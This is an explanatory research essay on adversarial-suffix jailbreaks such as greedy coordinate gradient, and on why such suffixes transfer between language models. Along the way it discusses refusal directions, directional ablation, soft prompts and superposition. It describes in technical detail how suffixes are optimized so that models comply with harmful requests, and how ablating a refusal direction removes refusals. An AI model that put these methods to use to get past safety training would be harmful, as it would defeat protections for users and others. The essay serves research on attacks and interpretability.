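# What discrete optimization attacks reveal about the geometry of model objectives

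## What the attacks optimize and what "geometry" means here

Discrete optimization attacks are automated searches for a short piece of text that changes how a language model responds. An attacker appends the text to a request that the model would normally refuse, and the model answers it. This optimized suffix often looks like nonsense, with word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of several languages. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced the best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Some of the suffixes it found worked on many different requests to one model (universality), and some worked on models not used in the search (transfer).

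The search tunes a string to the weights of particular networks, so it is puzzling that the string also transfers to others. One explanation is that separately trained models represent similar features of text, and that the strings act on those features. Whether this is right depends on what the search looks for, which is quite narrow, and on what "directions" inside a model are.

### How a chat model gets from text to a reply

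A language model reads and writes text as tokens, a fixed set of words and word pieces. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the token, and from then on it works with vectors alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation as follows, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

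$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attn is the attention step, which reads the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a step that reads only the current position. Each step adds its output to a running total at the current position, called the residual stream. The residual stream's value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

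Chat software also wraps the user's text in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. The model therefore computes the first token of its reply at a template position, after the suffix. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so a suffix can affect the reply only by changing what attention brings forward. Because this is true of every suffix that works, showing that attention is involved doesn't help us choose between explanations.

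### How training produces refusals

After pretraining alone, a model has learned to continue text and rarely refuses anything. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, through its published training stages. The pretrained version rarely refused, while every later version refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. After pretraining, developers train a model on requests paired with good responses, and then usually on feedback about its own responses. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal, typically a short apology or a statement that the model cannot help.

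Refusal messages are very uniform. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. They then forced pretrained models without safety training to start their replies with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma-7B.

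Pretraining already teaches a model how a refusal continues, so safety training can get most of the visible effect by making a few opening tokens more probable. This seems to be roughly what happened. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers, token by token, and found that the probabilities differed most at the first few positions. When they forced the chat models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over half. Part of the reason is that people do not naturally write training examples in which an assistant starts on a harmful answer and then refuses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that if a pretrained model continues any long enough opening in a consistent way, training on examples or preferences mainly changes the early tokens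 of the reply.

It is less clear how far this generalizes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits the idea in selected models, but warns against concluding that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end. Some developers also no longer train for refusal as such. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but safe-completion training, which focuses on the content of the output, for GPT-5 Thinking. Llama-2-Chat and the other open models in the early suffix experiments were trained to refuse.

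### The attacker's loss

If refusal hangs on the opening tokens, an attacker has something definite to aim at. The attacker chooses an opening for the reply, usually a few words that agree to the request and restate it, and searches for a suffix that makes this opening probable. Let $x$ be the whole input and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_H$ the tokens of the chosen opening. The attacker's loss, as Zou and colleagues define it, is the negative log-probability of the opening:

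$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^*_{1:H} \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_j \mid x, y^*_{<j})$$

The loss is a function that assigns one number to each input string. If the model gives the opening a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The search changes only the suffix tokens and leaves the request and the model's weights fixed. For a universal suffix, the search sums the losses over many requests, and for a transferable one, it also sums them over several models.

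The attacker's loss is different from the model's training objective. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to do well on a very large number of texts or rated replies. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to fit a chosen target. A different target opening would give a different loss over the same strings in the same model. A low point of the attacker's loss therefore depends on both the model and the target, and cannot by itself reveal the training objective.

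The loss is a proxy even for what the attacker wants, which is a reply that carries out the request. There are too many such replies to list, so the loss targets the opening instead. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that begins by agreeing will continue in the same "mode", and the results of Qi and colleagues explain why this so often works.

Still, a low loss and a changed behavior do not always occur together. Zou and colleagues tried an older search method, AutoPrompt, on two tasks with the open chat model Vicuna-7B. It forced the model to output an exact prescribed text in only 25% of cases but got it to attempt 95% of harmful requests, so an attack can change behavior without coming close to full control of the output. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) found that even a loss near zero often gave incomplete or unfaithful replies, and that lower losses did not bring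 more successes.

The loss also depends on how a model usually phrases its answers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports the loss on a standard affirmative opening to a harmless request for a blog post about programming. The loss differed between models and was extremely high for several safety-focused versions, probably because their training had used openings of the same form. A high loss in that case is weak evidence that the model would not help. The search can also overfit. In one run by Zou and colleagues, success on models not used in the search rose and then fell, while the loss on the models used in it flattened out.

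The attack success rate is the share of requests on which a string produces the unwanted behavior according to some judge, so it depends on the choice of judge. Arditi and colleagues used both a check for stock refusal phrases and a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, because a reply can avoid every stock phrase and still be incoherent or harmless.

### Choosing tokens with gradients

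With an image, an attacker can lower a loss by computing its gradient and adjusting every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Text does not allow such small changes because each position in the suffix must hold a whole token, and comparing all possible swaps exactly would require running the model once for each.

The way round this is older than chatbots. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to fool a classifier of news articles by changing single characters. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for the character present and a 0 everywhere else, and took the gradient of the loss with respect to those entries. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ moves the 1 from one entry to another, so a linear estimate of the change in loss is

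$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap at once. The same method works for tokens because, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) points out, looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the current token's embedding $e_a$, the estimate for a new token with embedding $e_b$ is $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$.

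*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the idea to language models to extract factual knowledge from them, and used the estimate to shortlist promising tokens for one position. Zou and colleagues kept the shortlist but let the search consider all positions of the suffix at each step. GCG then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, measures the exact loss of each, and keeps the best. The seemingly minor change from AutoPrompt had a large effect. When Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix for 25 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

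A made-up two-dimensional example shows why the exact check is necessary. Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0) and three candidate replacements, and the gradient at that embedding is (−1, 2).

| Candidate embedding | Step from (1, 0) | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −2 | +0.3 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | +3 | not checked |

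The estimate ranks (1, −1) first, but that swap would increase the loss. The forward pass measures the actual loss, so the search takes (2, 0) instead. Both steps have length 1, but the estimate fails for (1, −1) because the loss curves more sharply along the second axis than along the first. If the curvature is quadratic, going a fraction $t$ of the way to (1, −1) changes the loss by $-2t + 2.3t^2$, which is lowest a little under halfway there and positive at the end. No token lies at that lowest point. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that this kind of linear estimate is most accurate close to where the gradient was taken, and a token swap can be a long jump.

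Cardoso and colleagues measured the estimate's accuracy in a related setting, where they used GCG to find text that activates a chosen internal feature of the model Gemma 2 2B. The shortlisted swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranks, so a top-ranked token was hardly more likely to help than one further down, although the largest gains clustered near the top. The estimate was also too low for some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. Runs from the same starting text reached different activation levels, with a median spread of a fifth of the feature's strongest activation on ordinary text.

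Some tokens in a finished string may be there only because a noisy ranking happened to offer them, so it is risky to read meaning into the string. The strings look nonsensical because nothing in the attacker's loss rewards fluent text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) added a term that does, and the attack quickly weakened as the term was given more weight. The paper also estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. A search that needs this much computation and gets stuck this easily finds one low point in the loss, and there may be very many.

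### Features, directions and steering

The loss has a geometry in the sense that it defines a landscape over strings. When researchers speak of the geometry of refusal, they mean how activations are laid out inside the model. The two are connected because the gradient that guides the search passes back through those activations. But the search scores strings only by how probable they make the target opening, regardless of which internal changes raise that probability.

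A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as being in French or making a harmful request. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, where an activation that extends further along the direction represents the feature more strongly. Models probably represent more features than the space has dimensions, in which case the directions overlap and moving an activation along one also changes how strongly it represents other features.

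The direction that matters most here is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran each of their models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

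This gives one candidate vector for each layer and template position. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while least disturbing other behavior.

Two interventions use such a vector. A steering vector $v$ is one that an experimenter adds to the activations during a run, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Directional ablation does the reverse job of deleting whatever lies along a direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

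$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$$

If $x$ is (2, 1) and $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation extends 2 units along the direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat{r}$.

Arditi and colleagues tested both on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Ablation at every layer and position made the models answer harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Such experiments are stronger evidence than finding a direction that correlates with refusal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

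The name "refusal direction" is a little misleading. The formula compares harmful with harmless requests, so the vector may well mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. The vector also depends on how developers trained the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three pretrained models to refuse, and each method produced a different refusal direction within the same model. Training on written-out reasoning produced the most distinctive direction.

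Labunets offers a reason why a single direction works so well. In OLMo 2 1B, the differences between individual harmful prompts and the harmless average had a stable rank (a measure of how many directions the variation effectively occupies) of only about 1 to 3, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Labunets attributes this partly to repetitive refusal openings in the training data. After fine-tuning on more varied openings, the stable rank rose and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal. This is a case study of one small model, but if the result holds more widely, models could have similar refusal geometry because their developers trained them on similarly worded refusals, which would be a much weaker similarity than sharing a concept of harm.

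### Three rival explanations

The attacker's loss rewards any mechanism that produces the chosen opening. Cardoso and colleagues note that a behavioral target can have several sufficient mechanisms, such as suppressing refusal directions or hijacking attention. There are at least three possible explanations of the strings.

According to the shared-features account, separately trained models represent many of the same properties of text, and a suffix works by activating or suppressing some of these shared features. *From Stories to Features* (2026) gives the account some initial support by describing suffixes that shift safety-related features in several models before the reply begins. "Shared" has to mean that features with the same role respond to the same strings. The vectors themselves can't be the same, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions.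 If the account is right, a string that transfers should move corresponding features in both models, and reversing that movement should bring the refusal back.

The general-mechanism account doesn't require the models to share concepts. These models all use attention, and a suffix that draws enough of it at the template positions could crowd out the harmful request, whatever the suffix means. Such a string might transfer because the models have similar architectures. Activity along the refusal direction would still drop, as Arditi and colleagues observed with suffixes, but it would drop because the request gets less attention.

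Alternatively, the strings may exploit quirks of one model's weights, or of one target opening and the loss built on it. If so, transfer should be rare and patchy, and small changes to the model, the template or the target should break the string. The flattening loss and falling transfer in the run by Zou and colleagues seem to fit this explanation.

The accounts are compatible, and two suffixes for the same model may work in different ways. Shared features and captured attention could each explain a drop along the refusal direction, so measuring the drop does not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed.

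## Theory: what transfer can and cannot show about a model's internals

Attacks transferred between image classifiers long before there were chatbots. An adversarial example is an image with a change too slight for a person to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A change computed on one classifier often fools others that share none of its weights. Two theories attribute this transfer to something the classifiers have in common, either the patterns they learn from data or the way they pack features together. Both theories come from work on images, so applying them to suffixes requires care.

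### Brittle patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, such as how furry an image looks. If the label $y$ is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

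$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test. Suppose photographs of dogs tend to contain a faint texture. The texture helps a classifier recognize dogs in ordinary photographs, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a cat without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use such patterns along with ears and tails.

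To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to a person. They chose a wrong label for each image, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier gave that label, and saved the altered image with the wrong label. They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. With randomly chosen wrong labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images in ten classes) was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content would answer incorrectly on ordinary images. Accuracy was still 43.7%, far above chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the right label in ordinary images.

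If so, classifiers that learn from similar data should pick up similar brittle patterns, and an attack that manipulates those patterns should transfer. Ilyas and colleagues used a classifier called ResNet-50 to make the mislabeled-looking images, then trained five types of network on them. The types that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. That is a correlation across only five architectures, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that don't transfer and found that a classifier can't learn anything useful from them. Nakkiran's result also means that brittle patterns can't be the only source of adversarial examples.

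The account is harder to apply to suffixes. A feature is "non-robust" only relative to a set of permitted changes, and for images these are changes that a person would miss, whereas a suffix is plainly visible. The equivalent claim for language models would be that the odd strings contain patterns that predict a cooperative reply in ordinary training text, and experiments on images can't establish that. Ilyas and colleagues also define a feature as a function of the input, and two networks could compute the same function through quite different internal steps. Even if their account of transfer is right, the models need not represent anything along similar directions.

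### Overlapping features as a weakness

The other theory does concern directions inside the network. It starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of numbers into fewer hidden dimensions and then try to reconstruct it. Without superposition, the first output depends only on the first input, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). The small entries are a side effect of the compression, and an attacker can exploit them all by changing the corresponding inputs at once. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to changes of up to a tenth of the average input's size. Elhage and colleagues did not test transfer, remarking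 only that superposition could arguably predict it if correlations in the data largely determine how features are arranged.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked this out in detail. Suppose an activation $h$ is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by how active the feature is, $a_i$. A later part of the network reads feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

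$$v_j^{\mathsf{T}} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^{\mathsf{T}} v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so interference stays small. An attacker can look for an unusual combination of active features in which many small terms add up to a large total.

Their Proposition 1 gives the best such combination for a simple network with two linear steps. The network turns the input $x$ into an activation $h = W_e x$, and then computes a score for each class, $z_c = w_c^{\mathsf{T}} h$. The attacker wants class $k$ to overtake class $j$, using a change $\delta$ whose length is at most $\epsilon$. Since $\delta$ moves the activation by $W_e \delta$, the gap $z_k - z_j$ grows by

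$$(w_k - w_j)^{\mathsf{T}} W_e \, \delta = g^{\mathsf{T}} \delta, \qquad g = W_e^{\mathsf{T}} (w_k - w_j)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^{\mathsf{T}}\delta$ is at most the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$, and it reaches this maximum only when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$. If $g$ isn't zero, the best attack is therefore

$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

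Entry $i$ of $g$ is $v_i^{\mathsf{T}}(w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is now the column of $W_e$ for input $i$. The attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between $v_i$ and $w_k - w_j$, the difference between the two classes, even if that input is evidence for neither class.

Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where each class has one input and the network uses the same direction to write and read it. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 follows (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the attack is zero and the attacker doesn't change its input. If it lies along (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41. The overlaps for classes 1 and 2 are −1 and +1, so the attacker makes its largest change to class 3's input, which has nothing to do with either class. This would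 look arbitrary to anyone who couldn't see the directions. If suffixes work the same way, this would explain how a string can have an effect that seems unrelated to its content.

They tested the proposition on networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input after compressing that input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. Gradient-based attacks closely matched the predicted ones. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions, it was about zero.

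The match is weak evidence about superposition, because Proposition 1 holds for any linear network of this form, with or without superposition. It mostly confirms that the gradient search finds the best attack. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise cautions that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the cause. The control experiments are better evidence. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

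The experiment on transfer varied the correlations in the training data. Overlap causes the most interference between features that often occur together, so the best arrangements give those features little overlap. Stronger correlations therefore leave fewer good arrangements. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlating the classes in pairs raised transfer to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement up to rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred.

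The rotation itself makes no difference to the attack. If a second network has $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for some rotation $Q$, then $Q^{\mathsf{T}}Q$ is the identity matrix and

$$(QW_e)^{\mathsf{T}}(Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^{\mathsf{T}} Q^{\mathsf{T}} Q \, (w_k - w_j) = W_e^{\mathsf{T}}(w_k - w_j)$$

so both networks have the same best attack. This is about as clear a mechanism as the shared-features account could ask for. The data shape the arrangement of features, which in turn determines the attacks, so networks that learn from similar data are vulnerable to similar attacks.

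### From toy networks to real ones

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, and inserted a narrow layer just before the classes were scored. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the changed pixels pushed each class's score and compared this with how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack. They left out the original and target classes because those would match by construction. When the layer had only 2 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89. One attack that changed the model's prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps.

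With 10 dimensions for the ten classes, however, the correlation dropped to 0.16, while the attacks kept working. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Most of the vulnerability with the widest layer must therefore come from something other than overlap between class directions. This is consistent with the paper, which claims that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but does not claim that it is necessary. A strong correlation also appeared without a narrow layer. In that case, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

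When they started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images, the class directions ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time, so the runs no longer shared an arrangement. They attribute this to near-perfect accuracy, which leaves no consistently confusable classes to shape the geometry. Language models are also pretrained on enormous datasets, but they never get close to perfect accuracy at predicting the next token, so it's hard to say whether separately trained language models would share an arrangement.

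In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that training toy models against attacks reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations with a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. The activations of more robust classifiers were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images did in the last stage of the network, but a weaker, one-step attack hardly increased the number.

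Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change the amount of superposition in a real model to see whether its robustness changed. The survey also describes work by Bereska and colleagues, who estimate the number of features differently and find that this number can rise as a model becomes more robust. The causal link between superposition and robustness is fairly secure in toy models, but in real models the evidence for it depends on which proxy for superposition one trusts.

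None of these experiments involved optimized suffixes or language models. A suffix search also can't take the ideal step from Proposition 1, because it has to jump from one token embedding to another. The nearest evidence from language models comes from Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*. In two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, they used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that seem unrelated in meaning but have overlapping directions. Steering a model along one feature of a pair made words associated with the other more probable.

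Some of these pairs occurred in both small models, so Gong and colleagues tried them on larger ones using text alone. They put snippets that activate one feature in front of a prompt and counted how often words for the other feature in the pair entered the 30 most probable next tokens. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, location words did so 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% after random snippets. For science words on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the figures were nearly equal, at 20.4% and 20.2%. Some overlaps may well recur across language models, but these effects are much smaller than that of a suffix that overturns a refusal.

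### Same behavior in different coordinates

The argument so far has run from shared internals to transfer. Using transfer as evidence about internals requires the reverse inference, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is difficult. Text suffixes often transfer between language models, but two earlier studies had failed to transfer adversarial images between vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. To explain the difference, Gupta and colleagues proposed that transfer depends on where the attacker intervenes. An input attack changes the data a model receives, while a representation attack changes the activations inside it. A suffix is an input attack, and a steering vector is the same kind of intervention as a representation attack.

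Their theorem concerns two networks that behave identically. Network A computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is an activation with $H$ dimensions and $w$ is the vector that reads the output from it. Network B stores the same information in different coordinates. For any invertible matrix $Q$, let $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $\tilde w = Q^{\mathsf{T}} w$. Its output is

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\mathsf{T}} w) \cdot (Q^{-1} \phi(x)) = w \cdot (Q Q^{-1} \phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

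The networks agree on every input, including those an attacker has altered, so input attacks transfer perfectly. Suppose instead that the attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to both networks' activations. A's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, but B's changes by $(Q^{\mathsf{T}} w) \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$. The two changes are equal only in special cases.

For example, suppose networks A and B store the same two numbers in opposite orders. A outputs the number in its first position and B outputs the number in its second, so they give the same output for every input. But adding 1 to the first position raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

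With more dimensions, the result depends on how the coordinates differ. Gupta and colleagues consider the case where $Q$ is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The most effective vector of length $\epsilon$ against A points along $w$, so $\delta = \epsilon w / \lVert w \rVert$. The transfer ratio is its effect on B divided by its effect on A:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Q\delta)}{w \cdot \delta} = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

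where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A random rotation sends $w$ in a uniformly random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/H$. The average of $R$ itself is zero, since positive and negative values are equally likely. When $H$ is large, $R$ is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

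$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Several language models with around 8 billion parameters have 4,096-dimensional activations, for which the formula gives $\sqrt{2/(\pi \times 4096)} \approx 0.012$. A representation attack would typically keep a little over 1% of its strength and push in the wrong direction half the time. The bound on larger values, $\Pr(|R| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$, limits the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the strength to about 3 in a billion.

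The half of the theorem about input attacks is true almost by definition, since networks that compute the same function respond identically to the same inputs. It is useful because it shows how little these shared responses tell us about the networks' internals. Real models don't compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues note that they may differ by more than a rotation, so the theorem can't predict which suffixes will transfer to which models.

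### Testing the distinction

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in trained networks. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Pixel changes that fooled some of these classifiers worked nearly as well on the rest. Activation changes fooled the classifiers they were made for but mostly failed on the others, apart from some success at the earliest layer tested. Making the activation changes larger, or optimizing them against up to seven classifiers at once, did not help them transfer.

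For language models they used soft prompts, which are vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings. These vectors can take any values, so they need not correspond to any text. They optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then gave the same vectors to other models of equal width. Across eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the soft prompts seldom increased harmful output on any model except the one they were made for. The optimization was unstable, with results that varied a lot between random seeds, and they say this limits their conclusions. They also compared their results with the earlier text-suffix results of Zou and colleagues instead of testing suffixes on the same eight models, so differences between the models could explain part of the contrast.

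A further test suggests that coordinates do matter. Fine-tuning one Llama model on three datasets and saving it at several stages produced 13 closely related versions. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these versions, which had also kept nearly the same coordinates. When two of them processed the same text, the average cosine similarity between their activations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

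Gupta and colleagues also ran GCG on 16 vision-language models, without images. They optimized each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14, where a single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. Success tended to be higher on models built on the same family of language model as the two used for optimization, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference. Some successful suffixes made the original target replies *less* probable than unsuccessful ones did, yet still produced helpful answers to harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the suffixes triggered a general override of the model's instructions. It is at least further evidence that the attacker's loss poorly predicts what a suffix does.

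This also offers an answer to the original puzzle. In these models, a component called a projector converts the encoded picture into vectors that the language model takes as input, and each model's projector does so differently. An adversarial image would then act like a change to the activations, in coordinates specific to one model. Noise optimized directly on the projector's output did transfer, which supports this explanation.

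When a suffix transfers, we learn that two models respond to it in the same way, but not that their activations share coordinates or that the suffix takes effect through the same steps. Two programs can give the same answer to every addition problem even if one carries digits and the other looks up the result in a table. Of the three rival explanations, regular transfer counts against the idea that suffixes only exploit quirks of one model's weights. It can't distinguish shared features from a general mechanism such as captured attention, because both would make models behave alike. Because the two models' activations may not share coordinates, a steering vector copied from one independently trained model to another will probably fail, even if a single suffix works on both.

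### Could the features still correspond?

A defender of the shared-features account can accept all of this and reply that two networks can share features without sharing coordinates. This is true of the theorem's two networks, which have the same features by construction, so the theorem is no evidence against corresponding features. If a direction $v$ represents French in network A, then $Q^{-1}v$ represents French in network B, and the same goes for every other feature. The representation attack failed only because the attacker didn't translate $\delta$ into B's coordinates. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to B's activations would have changed the output by $(Q^{\mathsf{T}}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\delta) = w \cdot \delta$, exactly as in A.

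A translation is likely to be necessary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden activations of their basic toy model doesn't change its behavior if the weights are rotated to match, and they suggest that a transformer's residual stream likewise has no preferred coordinates. The measurements by Gupta and colleagues are compatible with this. Besides cosine similarity, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs and so ignores rotations. Independent language models scored below 0.05 on cosine similarity, but some pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, as one would expect if they had nearly the same geometry in different coordinates. Other pairs scored only about 0.4. A large component common to all inputs could have inflated the high CKA scores, because the formula in the paper does not subtract the average activation.

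Superposition can also hide a correspondence. Liu (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proves that standard similarity measures depend on how a network packs its features as well as on which features it has. Two networks with identical features can therefore look less alike than two that share only some. Liu restored the measured similarity by using sparse autoencoders to recover the features before comparing them. In pretrained vision and language models, the recovered features were also more alike than the raw activations. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar increases for toy models and vision networks. The survey cautions that higher agreement between recovered features doesn't prove that the autoencoders have found the features the networks use.

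The reply shows that corresponding features are possible, and perhaps likely. It doesn't show that transfer is evidence for them. Proposition 1 makes this easy to see. Give the second network $W_e' = Q^{-1}W_e$ and $w_c' = Q^{\mathsf{T}}w_c$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix and need not be a rotation. Its best input attack points along

$$(Q^{-1}W_e)^{\mathsf{T}} \, Q^{\mathsf{T}}(w_k - w_j) = W_e^{\mathsf{T}}(w_k - w_j)$$

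which is the same as before. But a matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the angles between features, so two features that overlap heavily in one network may barely overlap in the other. Shared geometry is enough to produce shared attacks, as Stevinson and colleagues showed, but shared attacks don't require it. Transfer tracked geometry so closely in their toy networks partly because those networks learned to write and read each class along nearly the same direction. Language models may not do this. This example also assumes that a linear map connects the two networks at all, which may be untrue of two language models.

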